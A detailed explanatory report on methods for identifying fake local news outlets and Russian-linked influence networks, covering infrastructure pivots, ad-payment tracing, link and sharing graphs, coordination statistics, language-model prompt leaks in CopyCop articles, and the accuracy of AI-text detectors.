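Using a language model to vet the flagged sites may not clear small sites that were flagged by mistake. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an audit of nine models by Yang and Menczer, in which the larger models tended to refuse to rate little-known sources and the smaller ones made more mistakes. The models' ratings agreed with one another much more than with those of human experts, so agreement among several models is less reassuring than it seems. In related work, Yang and Menczer found that models tended to rate left-leaning sites as more credible, which would put small conservative outlets at a disadvantage.

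### What a reviewer has to settle

A flag is only a reason to look at a site. Before calling the site a fake outlet, a reviewer has to establish that it presents itself as a news organisation and that it either has no real newsroom or hides its real operator. An outlet run by a laid-off reporter could settle this with a phone call and an introduction to someone at the town hall. An exile outlet might need a press-freedom group to vouch for it privately.

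The reviewer should also look for an innocent explanation of each clue and check whether the site has changed hands. An old domain can make a site look more trustworthy than it is. About two-thirds of the mostly machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing had existed before 2023. One of them, CGS.org, used to belong to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. A reviewer can usually spot such a change in a minute or two by looking at an archived copy of the site.

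If the site doesn't name its owner, the reviewer should ask and allow reasonable time for an answer. A lack of reply doesn't prove that the site is fake, since small publishers miss emails. If the reviewer still can't tell who runs the site, the accurate label is "operator unknown" rather than "fake". Claiming that the site belongs to a network requires separate evidence, because a site can be a front without belonging to one.

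A wrong label can cost a site advertising income. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard's list of content farms connects directly to advertising platforms such as The Trade Desk, so that brands can keep their adverts off the listed sites. A local paper listed by mistake could lose income before its editor learned that the list existed. Publishers of such lists should therefore tell each site why it is listed and how to appeal, and should recheck old entries as domains change hands.

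## Linking sites through infrastructure

A confirmed fake outlet is often the best lead to others, because an operator who sets up many sites usually reuses something across them. Investigators call it a "pivot" when they use a shared trait to get from a known site to others.

A pivot is stronger evidence when fewer unrelated sites have the same trait. Millions of sites use WordPress publishing software, so the fact that two suspicious newspapers both use it is not evidence that they are linked. If both newspapers were registered with the same email address, they very probably have the same operator or web designer.

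### Registration dates and email addresses

The registration date is the easiest trait to look up but one of the weakest for linking sites. About 380,000 domains are registered each day. If one in a thousand had a name that sounded like a newspaper, about 380 unrelated sites with such names would share each date. The time of day is more useful because registries usually record it to the second, and a run of similar names registered seconds apart probably came from a single order.

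Far fewer sites share an email address, since normally only one person or team controls it. Most public registration records have left out the address since 2018, when the European Union's data protection law took effect. Companies such as DomainTools keep old copies of the records, so an investigator can sometimes recover an address that the holder later hid. This doesn't work if the holder used a privacy service from the start.

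The investigator should also look at the other domains registered with the address. If they include sites for a bakery and two dentists, the address probably belongs to a web designer who buys domains for clients.

### Server addresses

Several services record which domains have pointed to which IP address, so an investigator can look up a fake newspaper's address and find the other domains that have used it. If the address belongs to a private server, which one customer rents, those domains usually belong to that customer. Forty local newspapers alone at one address are strong evidence of a common operator, but the same forty among 2,000 shops and blogs might share only a hosting company. The domains must also have used the address at the same time, because hosting companies reassign addresses when customers leave.

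A content delivery network such as Cloudflare hides the server's address, but investigators may still find it. Older DNS records will show it if the site was online before its operator switched to Cloudflare, and sometimes the operator protects the main site but forgets a subdomain. Scanning services such as Censys connect to servers across the internet and store the security certificate each one presents. Searching those certificates for the newspaper's name can reveal the server behind the delivery network.

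### Certificates and subdomains

A certificate that covers several domains is good evidence that they have the same operator, because the issuer checks that the applicant controls each one. However, content delivery networks and some hosting companies put unrelated customers on the same certificate. An investigator can usually recognise these shared certificates from the other domains listed on them.

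Subdomains are stronger evidence still, because only someone who controls a domain can create subdomains under it. The exception is a domain whose owner sells subdomains to the public. CopyCop used at least two addresses under eu.com, where anyone can buy a name. Recorded Future looked for more CopyCop sites there and found no larger cluster. Treating everything under eu.com as suspicious would have been a mistake.

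### Analytics and advertising accounts

Google Analytics, a free service that counts a site's visitors, needs a code in each page to identify the account that receives the data. Anyone can read this code in the page's source. Two sites with the same code normally send their visitor data to the same person. Facebook and the Russian company Yandex have similar codes for their own services.

Google Analytics codes used to be even more useful for linking sites. The old codes contained the account number, which connected an operator's sites even if each had its own code. In 2023 Google moved to a format without the account number, and two sites in one account now match only if the operator reuses a code. Archived copies of older pages still contain the old numbers.

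Shared advertising accounts can also link sites. Many sites publish a file called ads.txt, which lists the companies allowed to sell their advertising space and the account number at each one. The file separates accounts that the publisher controls directly from those of resellers, who sell space for many publishers. A shared direct account is a serious lead, but a shared reseller may mean only that two sites signed up with the same middleman. Similarly, unrelated sites can share an analytics code if a marketing agency uses one code for all its clients.

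Many suspicious sites have no advertising account that could link them to other sites. Science Feedback's *Online misinformation pays. Why?* found Google display ads on 48.1% of low-credibility websites, compared with 79.2% of high-credibility ones. *Before & After* (2024) reports that advertising networks have withdrawn mostly from unpopular misinformation sites and kept their ties to popular ones. New fake newspapers have few readers, so tracing shared advertising accounts is probably least useful for them.

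### Templates and leftover text

Templates usually come with sample content, and hurried operators forget to replace it. Several sites in Truefact, CopyCop's fake fact-checking service, used a WordPress template called Zeen News, whose sample newspaper is The World Times. The Turkish and Ukrainian sites still had that name at the top of the page.

The name "The World Times" could appear on the site of anyone who bought the template and didn't finish setting it up, so by itself it doesn't show that two sites have the same owner. An investigator can still search for the name in a database of scanned pages, then check which of the results share a server with known sites.

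Text that the operator wrote is much rarer than text from a template. If the "about" pages of newspapers in Ohio and Nevada both promise to serve "the people of Tulsa", somebody almost certainly copied one from the other. The small icon in the browser tab can also link sites if the operator designed and reused it, but many sites keep the template's icon.

### CopyCop, step by step

Recorded Future's chain starts with the 35 American newspapers registered on 29 January 2025. Cloudflare hid the server addresses of most of them, but the firm concluded that they were almost certainly on a single server at Linode, Akamai's virtual server rental company. Recorded Future doesn't explain how it found the address, though it links to a Censys record of the server. A virtual server normally has one customer, so this is much better evidence of a common operator than the shared registration date.

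The same server also hosted a Swahili site aimed at Africa, on a subdomain of Truefact. Truefact's domain dated from March 2025, and from 1 July nine of its subdomains carried CopyCop sites. Whoever controlled the domain must have created all nine or let someone else do so, which makes this the most certain step in linking the sites.

Two of the subdomains had at first shown copies of two sites that Recorded Future already knew about, both CopyCop sites from France's 2024 snap election. This is weak evidence on its own, because anyone can copy a public website. But Truefact's German subdomain was on a server in Russia that almost certainly also hosted older CopyCop sites and several personal projects of John Mark Dougan, who very likely runs the network. This is stronger evidence, because an outsider would have had trouble getting onto that server.

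The 35 newspapers are therefore linked to Dougan through Truefact, and that link fails if any step in it is wrong. If the Linode server had turned out to be shared, Truefact would still be CopyCop's, but attributing the 35 newspapers would require other evidence.

The operators separated the French sites more carefully. They spread the sites over seven IP addresses and registered them with at least 43 throwaway email accounts at Gmail, Proton Mail and Zoho Mail. Recorded Future lists the accounts and the sites separately, and outsiders can't check which account registered which site in almost all cases. One account was named after the fake royalist party, and it would not have linked the party's site to any others if it had registered only that site.

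The firm also links to a search that combines weak traits. It looks for sites that have a French domain ending, use WordPress and sit on one hosting company's network. Each trait is common, but far fewer sites should have all three.

### Mirrors that may be an accident

Many of the French sites also had an odd second address, made by putting one outlet's full domain in front of another's. Actualités pour tous, for example, appeared as a subdomain of Express Actus. Recorded Future found these addresses in public certificate logs and believes the operators made them as mirrors, or duplicate copies, so that a site would stay online if its main domain went down.

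cPanel, a program that many hosting companies give their customers for managing websites, may have created these subdomains automatically. It can do this when a customer adds a second domain to an account, and it can also obtain certificates for the new addresses, which then appear in the public logs. If cPanel created the mirrors, the operators may not have known that they existed.

An accidental mirror would be better evidence of a link, because it would mean that both outlets were in the same hosting account. A deliberate mirror would show only that someone who controlled Express Actus wanted a copy of the other site there. The pattern looks more accidental than deliberate. Recorded Future's list contains 37 mirrors under 20 domains, most of which have exactly two, and outlets named after French regions tend to appear under other regional outlets. This is what one would expect if someone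 set up the sites in small batches, with about three to an account.

Without the mirrors, the list of about 140 entries has only about 100 separate domains, so the firm's figure of 141 French news outlets seems to count many of them twice. Counting Truefact as one domain as well would reduce CopyCop's total for 2025 from about 300 sites to about 250.

### Following payments

Servers and registrations show how someone built a site, and advertising data can show how it makes money. When a page loads, the reader's browser usually asks an advertising company for an ad, and the request contains a code that identifies the site or account to credit. Researchers can load the page themselves and record the request.

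The Finnish company CheckFirst and journalists from seven countries collected data on 45,931 advertising transactions between January and October 2026, according to The Insider's *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue* (2026). They identified more than 180 disinformation sites in Europe that earned money through AdNow, AdsKeeper and MGID, three advertising platforms with links to Russia.

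The journalists examined 92 of these sites in detail and identified at least six networks, aimed mainly at Romania, Ukraine, the Czech Republic, Poland and Armenia. The operators used at least 34 fake Facebook pages with clickbait headlines to send readers to sites that looked like real news outlets. Much of the content was AI-generated, and the stories exaggerated Russian victories and Ukrainian losses. Even so, the investigators think the operators may have mainly wanted advertising revenue.

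A shared advertising company is weak evidence that sites are linked. *The Kremlin's Digital Pirates* (Ilie, 2026) describes an earlier stage of the work, in which custom software tracked more than 100,000 ads on 131 Eastern European sites over five months. AdNow's ads also appeared on the website of România TV, a national broadcaster, so carrying them does not show that a site belongs to a Russian network. A shared publisher account at AdNow would be stronger evidence, because the platform would then be crediting the same customer for both sites.

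A publisher account also tends to last longer than a server. An operator can move a site to another hosting company in an afternoon, but to replace the account they must apply again and may lose unpaid earnings. The account should also lead to a real person or company, because somebody has to receive the money. Outsiders can see only the account's code, though, and a foreign advertising company may have no reason to tell a journalist or a court who gets paid.

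Tracing ad payments misses sites that carry no ads, but an investigator might still find those sites through their servers. So the CheckFirst team used both methods. Old IP-address records linked AdNow's circle to Fazze, an agency that in 2021 offered European bloggers money to spread false claims about Western coronavirus vaccines. How much these links prove depends on who else was using the addresses at the time.

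Operators may buy advertising even if they don't sell it. Global Disinformation Index (2026) cites investigations which found that Meta earned $338,000 from at least 8,000 sponsored posts linked to Doppelganger between August 2023 and November 2024. That is at most about $42 a post. Meta has the payment records for those posts, which may be more revealing than anything on the cloned sites.

### Comparing sites in bulk

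Checking every trait by hand for 300 sites would take weeks, but the Information Laundromat, a free tool, automates much of the work. Peter Benzoni developed it for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, part of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, according to Indicator's *A look at the Information Laundromat*. The tool can search for copied text or scan a set of sites for shared traits, from IP addresses to details of their source code. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that the trait scan works better on a group of suspect sites than on just one.

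The tool's online guide, *The Information Laundromat*, sorts traits into three tiers. The top tier, "conclusive", includes analytics codes, certificates and IP addresses. The second tier, "associative", includes ads.txt files and neighbouring IP addresses, and the third covers common features such as publishing software and page styling.

The guide's labels imply more certainty than its explanations do. IP addresses are in the "conclusive" tier, but only "when valid", and the guide describes matches on shared hosting as unreliable. The domain ending is in the top tier too, although a shared .com ending is almost no evidence that two sites are linked. A user who reads only the tier could easily overrate a match. In a better example from the guide, several sites are connected through a Facebook code and a Cloudflare certificate, and the analyst keeps those with the matching code and discards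 those connected only through Cloudflare.

The guide gives no error rates for the tiers, and even a low rate would matter. Three hundred sites make 44,850 pairs, so if one unrelated pair in a thousand matched by chance, the tool could report about 45 false links. One false link can merge two real clusters, so an investigator should check by hand any link that is the only connection between two groups.

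To measure the tool's accuracy, researchers could run it on several hundred local newspapers whose owners are publicly known, some independent and some in chains, and check how often it groups them correctly. Fake networks are a poor test because nobody outside them has the full list of sites.

### Copied and planted traces

Someone who clones a newspaper's website may also copy its analytics code. Both sites then have the same account number, and an investigator comparing sites in bulk would wrongly conclude that they have the same owner. The real newspaper may also see the fake site's visitors in its own statistics. An investigator who finds such a match should check which site had the code first and whether one is imitating the other.

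An operator could also plant a code to make a site appear to belong to someone else, since the codes are public and take seconds to paste in. Server addresses can mislead too, because the holder of a domain decides which IP address it points to and doesn't need permission from whoever uses that address. A hostile operator could point a fake newspaper's domain at an innocent company's server, and the lookup records would show the two together even if the server never delivered a page of the newspaper.

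Subdomains and shared certificates are much harder to plant, because whoever creates them has to control the domains involved. Traces left before an operator knew anyone was watching are also more reliable. CopyCop's operators know they are being watched, because in March 2025 they registered a domain for a parody of NewsGuard, which has often written about Dougan. Recorded Future doesn't report any planted clues, but operators who mock investigators might also try to mislead them.

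Clues can disappear soon after someone publishes them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Who's behind this website?* strongly recommends keeping a diary of each step. The diary should record when the investigator saw each trait and include a saved copy, because otherwise nobody else may be able to check the link later.

### How operators have adapted

Operators have adapted mostly by sharing less infrastructure between sites. CopyCop's 35 American sites were registered on the same day and shared one server, while its French sites, which followed within weeks, used several servers and dozens of email accounts. Doppelganger's operators instead added a chain of steps between the link a reader clicks and the fake article. *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) describes this chain, which CORRECTIV's reporters traced with help from Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics organisation.

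Keeping sites completely separate takes money and work. A hundred newspapers with nothing in common would need a hundred hosting accounts, email addresses and designs, and someone would have to maintain them all without reusing anything. CopyCop used 43 email accounts to register about 100 French domains, an average of two or three per address. A language model can probably vary the designs, but operators may also need different payment cards, since many registrars ask for one.

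An operator can avoid most of this work by having fewer sites. The Hanover Institute had only one, and Storm-1516's false stories about Armenia ran in established Turkish outlets, so they required no new domains.

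## Following links and sharing accounts

False stories that need no new domains still have to reach readers, and investigators can trace how they spread. A link graph shows which websites link to or cite one another, and a sharing network shows which social media accounts or chat groups post links to each site.

In July 2025, the Foundation to Battle Injustice accused Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, of preparing to rig an election. According to Recorded Future, Lucas Leiroz, one of the foundation's contributors, republished the story on a site called Veterans Today and linked to a French version on one of CopyCop's Truefact subdomains. That link connects Leiroz to CopyCop even if the sites share no server.

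A link is better evidence about the site that contains it than about the site it leads to. The BBC, for example, can't stop a fake newspaper from linking to its site a hundred times.

### Finding unreliable sites through links

Search engines treat links as a sign of importance, so some sites exist only to link to others and raise their rankings. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, by Carragher, Williams and Carley, uses these "link schemes" to find unreliable news sites that nobody has listed yet. The researchers started with 1,179 known unreliable sites and found the ten sites that linked most to each. They kept 270 that linked heavily to at least three of the unreliable sites. These 270 also linked to about 11,600 other sites, and classifiers narrowed those to about 2,000 that looked like unreliable and politically extreme news outlets.

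The researchers then checked 200 of the 2,000 by hand. They found that 42% weren't news sites, but 83% of the rest were unreliable. Overall, 47% of the sample often carried misinformation. This is far better than the 5% Hounsel and colleagues got from live feeds, although the two teams used different definitions.

The method works best for established sites. Carragher and colleagues dropped every candidate with fewer than 10,000 incoming links, which would exclude almost any newly registered newspaper. The results also resembled the starting list, which was mostly American and leaned far right. About 80% of the sites they found were in the United States, and 65% of the news sites were on the extreme right. An investigator looking for Armenian fronts would need to start from Armenian examples.

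Old links can also reveal that a site has changed owners, because they often remain after its content is gone. If nearly all the links to a gardening site come from political blogs, the site probably used to cover a different subject. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) applies the same research to search engines and tests ways to stop link schemes from raising a news site's ranking.

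### What a graph neural network does

A graph neural network is a model that classifies each item in a network partly by the items connected to it. Each website starts with a list of numbers describing it, such as how many chat groups have shared its articles. The model averages the lists of the site's neighbours and combines the result with the site's own list, using weights learned from labelled examples. It repeats this several times, and after three rounds, for example, a site's numbers reflect sites up to three steps away. The model then converts the final numbers into a probability for each category.

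Keßler and colleagues applied this method to 24,658 English-language Telegram chats containing about 400 million messages, mostly from 2017 to 2023. They connected two news sites if the same chats shared both more often than chance would explain. They estimated chance from random networks in which each chat shared about as many sites, and each site appeared in about as many chats, as in the real data. Without this step, popular newspapers would have been connected to nearly every other site.

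The study covered 6,106 sites that already had a reliability score, based on ratings from six sources. The researchers divided them into unreliable, questionable and reliable sites, trained the models on 4,884 and tested them on the other 1,222.

| Method | Accuracy with article text | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Best graph neural network | 63% | 53% |
| Model with no network information | 55% | 47% |
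| Always answering "questionable" | 45% | 45% |

Adding network information raised accuracy by about 14% in relative terms when the model also used text, and by about 13% when it did not. Without either, the model barely beat labelling every site "questionable", and it labelled no site unreliable. The best graph network found 42 of the 171 unreliable sites without text and 101 with it. But a site's neighbours are a poor guide by themselves, since averaging their scores gave the right category only 38% of the time.

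### Larger link graphs

In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) built much larger networks from Common Crawl's web archive, each covering one month and containing more than 40 million sites and about a billion links. Their best model classified sites as credible or not with 85% accuracy, against 56% for the best earlier method they tested. However, about 98% of the labelled sites came from lists about phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank or shop to steal passwords. When the researchers trained the model only on misinformation labels and tested it on all types of site, its accuracy fell to 47%, so what it learned about misinformation did not help it recognise phishing. The 85% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would find fake newspapers.

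A second test, on 11,520 news sites that experts had rated from 0 to 1, is more relevant. Always guessing the average rating gave a typical error of 0.167. A model using only the text reduced the error to 0.118, adding the links reduced it to 0.111, and using several months of data reduced it to 0.107. Most of the improvement came from the text. Only 19% of the links in the networks for October to December 2024 appeared in all three months, so link graphs also go out of date quickly.

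### Why a score can't support an accusation

The best model in the Telegram study put about 450 of the 1,222 test sites in the wrong category. It could still help an investigator decide which of several thousand sites to read first, because ranking them with the model should put more unreliable sites near the top than a random order would. But an investigator who published the ranked list as findings would be wrong about many of the sites.

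The model also predicts how reliable a site is, not whether the site hides its operator. The Epoch Times, a newspaper with a real newsroom, was among the most shared sites in the Telegram data and scored below 0.33, in the unreliable category. A well-run front that published accurate articles could score much higher.

A site's score also depends partly on who shares its articles. If conspiracy groups took an interest in a murder that a small-town paper was covering, their members might share the paper's articles alongside links to unreliable sites. The paper's score could then fall even though its reporting had not changed.

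### Accounts that act together

Sharing networks can also connect accounts instead of sites. Researchers choose an action, such as posting a link or reposting a message, and a time window. They connect two accounts whenever both take that action on the same item within the window, then discard weak connections and look for groups of accounts that are unusually well connected to one another.

The choice of time window matters a lot. *Disinformation Echo-Chambers on Facebook* (2023) used 30 seconds. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) compares methods whose windows include five minutes for shared links and seven days for reposts. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) instead derived its limit from the data, by measuring the gaps between successive posts of the same link and fitting two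 overlapping patterns to them, one for near-simultaneous sharing and one for ordinary sharing.

In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested time windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 known influence operations. Short windows missed slower operations, while long ones could connect people who had merely reposted the same popular message. They also point out that coordination is often legitimate. Trade union members who all post the same message at noon would look much like an influence operation.

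### How often chance would do the same

Suppose ten strangers each post the same link once, at a random moment. The table shows how often two of them would post within 20 minutes of each other.

| Period over which they post | Chance for any two accounts | Pairs expected among the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 5% | 2.5 |
| 6 hours | 11% | 4.9 |
| 2 hours | 31% | 13.8 |

It is unremarkable for two accounts to share the same link at about the same time once, especially when the story is new and many people are sharing it. It is much more suspicious if they do this with every story for months, though they may simply follow the same Telegram channel and check it at the same time each day.

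Very active accounts also overlap more by chance. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, compared two pairs of accounts in data on a Cuban operation. Both pairs had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would produce such a match less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair. The researchers' best method, which adjusts for activity, had an average AUC of 0.75 over nine operations, ranging from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34, which is worse than guessing, for an Iranian one.

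Comparing suspect accounts with ordinary users can overturn a finding of coordination. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023) argued that different governments' operations were working together. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) added ordinary users who had discussed the same subjects, and found no statistically significant sign of coordination between any of the states it examined.

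Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tried four definitions of chance on 26 known operations. The least strict assumed that people post at any time of day, and the strictest that they post when others are sharing the same item. Standard methods should easily detect the operation in 84% of test cases under the least strict definition, but only 36% under the strictest. Under all four, the researchers found a tightly connected group in almost every case, even when its members were mostly ordinary users, so finding such a group is not evidence of an operation.

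They also calculated how large a group must be before software can find it. Each pair of accounts gets a score of −ln *p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that chance would produce timing at least as close. Pairs of unrelated accounts average zero. A standard method can find *k* coordinated accounts among *n* only if the group's average score exceeds about √*n* / (*k* − 1). Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 50 must average about 2, which corresponds to a typical *p* of one in 20. A group of ten must average about 11, or a *p* of one in 180,000. A few human promoters would therefore have to act together very often to be detected.

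### CopyCop's promoters

Automated accounts are easier to spot. Alethea, a US company that tracks online manipulation, recorded a network of them reposting one video at least 76 times in under a minute. The German foreign ministry found that thousands of Doppelganger accounts were active on some days and together posted more than once a second. According to DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025), thousands of accounts on X posted links that redirected readers to fake media sites.

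CopyCop relies more on people with followers. Recorded Future found that two of its promoters, "Sprinter Observer" and "Leandro Romão", had posted identical text within 20 minutes of each other. Both were sharing copies of the Foundation to Battle Injustice's articles published on a site called the London Times. A search limited to posts made within five minutes of each other would probably have missed them.

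The identical wording is much stronger evidence than the timing, because two people rarely write the same sentences independently. But in 20 minutes one promoter could see the other's post and copy it, or both could copy a third account. An investigator could check who posts first across many stories. If it is always the same person, the other is probably copying. If the order varies and the text has not appeared anywhere else, someone is probably sending it to both.

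There is some direct evidence that people send Storm-1516's material to promoters. Gnida Project reports that Daniel Gugger, probably Storm-1516's biggest promoter in German, told the broadcaster NDR that he got material from Raphael Machado, a Brazilian political activist. It also traced some of Gugger's posts to a second supplier, so one promoter may have several suppliers.

An account that has repeatedly shared an operation's stories is more likely to be connected to it than one that has shared a single story. Bloomberg identified more than 190 of Storm-1516's false stories, and one X account, Johnny Midnight, had published almost 60 of them, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). An investigator should also check how much else the account posts, since one that shares hundreds of political stories a day will share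 some false ones by accident. The first shares of an article on an obscure new site are stronger evidence than later ones, because somebody probably told the promoter about it.

Promoters can also lead investigators to new sites. In March 2026, Storm-1516 campaigns against Hungary's opposition linked to at least two recently created fake news sites. Investigators can then check the server and registration of sites they find this way.

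### Believers, clients and sites nobody shares

Many promoters may believe what they post. Gugger said nobody paid him. Alliance4Europe's *Storm-1516 and R-FBI* found that some early sharers of false stories about Germany's 2025 election were known pro-Russian activists posting under their own names. Others used pseudonyms but showed no sign of automation. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes a similar mixture of real influencers and invented people in Moldova. Sharing a front's articles therefore doesn't show that someone works for its operator, or even knows that it is a front.

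The same promoters may also serve several clients. Gnida Project's *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience* reports that Storm-1516's promoters shared videos in 2026 for "Stalin's Falcons", a brand that recruits workers for a Russian drone factory. Its researchers could not tell whether one organisation was behind all the promotion or whether someone running part of the network was working for several organisations.

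OpenAI found evidence that suggests a service for hire. A user connected with Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military channel, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services for unnamed clients, including a network of accounts to amplify the clients' material. Gnida Project traced some of the same user's content to accounts, including Johnny Midnight, that promote Storm-1516's stories.

Shared promoters can lead an investigator to put a site in the wrong cluster. REST Media, an anonymous site based in Serbia, used Storm-1516's promoters for months, but DFRLab linked it to Rybar. An investigator would need other evidence, such as a shared server or hosting account, to treat it as a CopyCop site.

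Some sites, such as CopyCop's idle American newspapers, have no promoters to follow. A site written for chatbots to read may not need anyone to share it, so an investigator may have only its infrastructure and text to examine.

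## Testing the text: machine, model and author

An investigator who has only a site's articles can try to work out whether a machine wrote them, which model it was, and which person or team was behind it. Current tests detect machine-written text well, at least in long English articles. They are much worse at identifying a privately run model, and they seldom identify the person or team.

### Prompt leaks

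A prompt leak can establish that a language model was used, without any detector. The operator's program usually sends the model its instructions, followed by the article to rewrite, in a single block of text. The reply is also a single block, and it sometimes includes a remark about the instructions. If the program copies the whole reply onto the site, it publishes the remark too.

Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, collected 2,646 articles that 84 of CopyCop's French sites had published between December 2024 and December 2025. The sites were already going offline, so the researchers saved what they could still reach. They used a language model to search the articles for leaks and found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites.

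The leaks appeared in 238 articles, or 9% of the total. Of these, 115 contained the model's comments on its instructions or on the source, such as a note that the original article didn't mention Macron. Another 81 included a claim to be an expert, often with "over 30 years of experience", and most of these were on one website. The other 42 contained stray English.

If leaks were scattered at random, a site with 25 articles, the median, would have about a 90% chance of at least one. Only 60% of the sites had any, so leaks are concentrated on certain sites. An investigator who finds none on one site should therefore check the other sites in its cluster.

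The counts are approximate because the researchers did not check the model's findings against human judgements. Some of the English may not come from a language model. One of the researchers' examples, "Subscribe to get the latest posts sent to your email", is the standard wording of a sign-up box that the Jetpack plugin adds to WordPress sites.

The most revealing leak is a checklist at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell, in which the model reports on each of its ten instructions. It had to extract the article, rewrite it in French, change the wording but keep the substance, and leave out other media. It also had to condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them, and write positively about Putin. The last instruction was not to write about anyone the original didn't mention.

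According to the model's checklist, the article condemns Macron with the phrase "we firmly oppose". That phrase actually introduces a rejection of conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears in the article. The checklist is therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted, but it doesn't reliably show what the model wrote.

A leak doesn't show that a site is a front, because a reporter at a genuine newspaper who pastes in a chatbot's whole answer leaves the same kind of trace. Anyone can also type a fake leak into an article, although leaks on 50 sites would be hard to explain that way.

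### Did the instructions shape the articles?

Icard and colleagues compared the CopyCop articles with 2,385 human-written articles on similar subjects, published in the same period by 12 titles linked to the French newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France.

The researchers found that, on average, 11% of the sentences in CopyCop's articles contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the newspapers' articles. Removing references to other media would lower the share of sentences with quotations.

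They also scored articles for objectivity. Names, dates, numbers and some neutral vague words counted as objective markers, while evaluative words and first-person words such as "I" and "our" counted as subjective ones. The score was the objective share of all markers. CopyCop averaged 0.55, against 0.74 for the newspapers, and scored lower on 19 of 20 topics.

The CopyCop articles were also more negative than the newspaper articles and, according to one sentiment model, became more negative towards the end. One article accused Macron's government of worsening the economy because it had "ignored the problem of high-end bicycle thefts". About 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles.

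The two collections differ in several ways, as the researchers acknowledge. One is machine-written propaganda from 84 sites and the other is human journalism from 12 titles, so the scores can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the politics. A human columnist who disliked Macron might also score 0.55. The checklist makes the instructions a more likely cause, because it asked for several of the differences. But the checklist comes from one article, and the researchers did not test whether the articles followed its instructions about Putin or about people not mentioned in the original.

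The style scores depend on French or English word lists and on having a comparable set of newspaper articles. Leaks are easier to look for in other languages, but finding none is not evidence that a person wrote the text.

### How detectors work

Most machine-written articles have no leak, so investigators need a detector. One of the two main kinds is the trained classifier. Its developers collect many texts they know to be human-written or machine-written, and adjust a model until it can tell them apart. Pangram's detector, which NewsGuard uses for its list of content farms, works this way. A classifier can fail on languages, subjects or models missing from its training data.

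Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so a detector can run an article through the model and record the probability of each word the writer used. The usual summary is perplexity, exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*), where *N* is the number of words and *p* is each word's probability. Perplexity would be 10 if every word had a probability of one in ten, and 50 if every word had a probability of one in fifty.

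Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, because models tend to choose likely words. But familiar human texts such as the Bible also have low perplexity. Binoculars, a well-known detector, compares a text's perplexity with the perplexity of one model's predictions as measured by a second model. This partly corrects for subjects that would raise the perplexity of any text.

Classifiers do better when their training covers the right material. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 detectors on 3.46 million texts in eight languages, including French and Russian, with news as one of six types of writing. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of machine-written texts a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right. The two best classifiers averaged about 95 out of 100, and Binoculars averaged 68. When other software paraphrased the texts, the classifiers'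 scores fell from nearly 100 to between 73 and 77.

A newer method is simply to ask a powerful general-purpose model. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that the best ones now match Pangram. They can also explain their answers and quote the relevant passages, which a reviewer can then check. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram.

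### Error rates on news and ordinary web pages

Desai and colleagues tested detectors on 24 existing datasets, which included news. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. The table shows how often these two, and two detectors in Visokay and colleagues' web study, wrongly flagged human text.

| Human text | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9,687 English documents | Pangram 4.1 | None |
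| The same documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | One |
| 20,100 web pages from before 2022 | Pangram 4 | Two |
| English-only web pages from before 2022 | Pangram's free model | 4.5% |
| Web pages from before 2022 in English and another language | Pangram's free model | 28.5% |

With no errors in 9,687 documents, the true error rate is probably below about 0.03%. But Desai and colleagues left out texts whose human authorship they doubted, so the documents were unusually clean. One of the researchers also works for Pangram.

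Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 because almost nobody was publishing machine-written text then, so nearly every flag was a mistake. They had set the free model to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it wrongly flagged a far larger share of these real pages. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that menus and other template text caused them. An investigator should therefore test only the article, not the whole page.

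The best detectors make few enough mistakes to be used in large surveys of news. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, which also has co-authors from Pangram, cites an outside test that found a false-alarm rate of 0.08%. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 150 of the paper's 186,000 articles. It flagged about 17,000 in total. A false alarm still matters to the person accused. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged almost all of it. The author denies using AI.

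Recent articles are harder to judge because nobody knows for certain who wrote them. Desai and colleagues tested models on 1,000 news articles newer than any of the models. The general-purpose models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles and flagged 0.5% to 5% of those Pangram classified as human-written. Where they disagreed, either Pangram or the model could be wrong.

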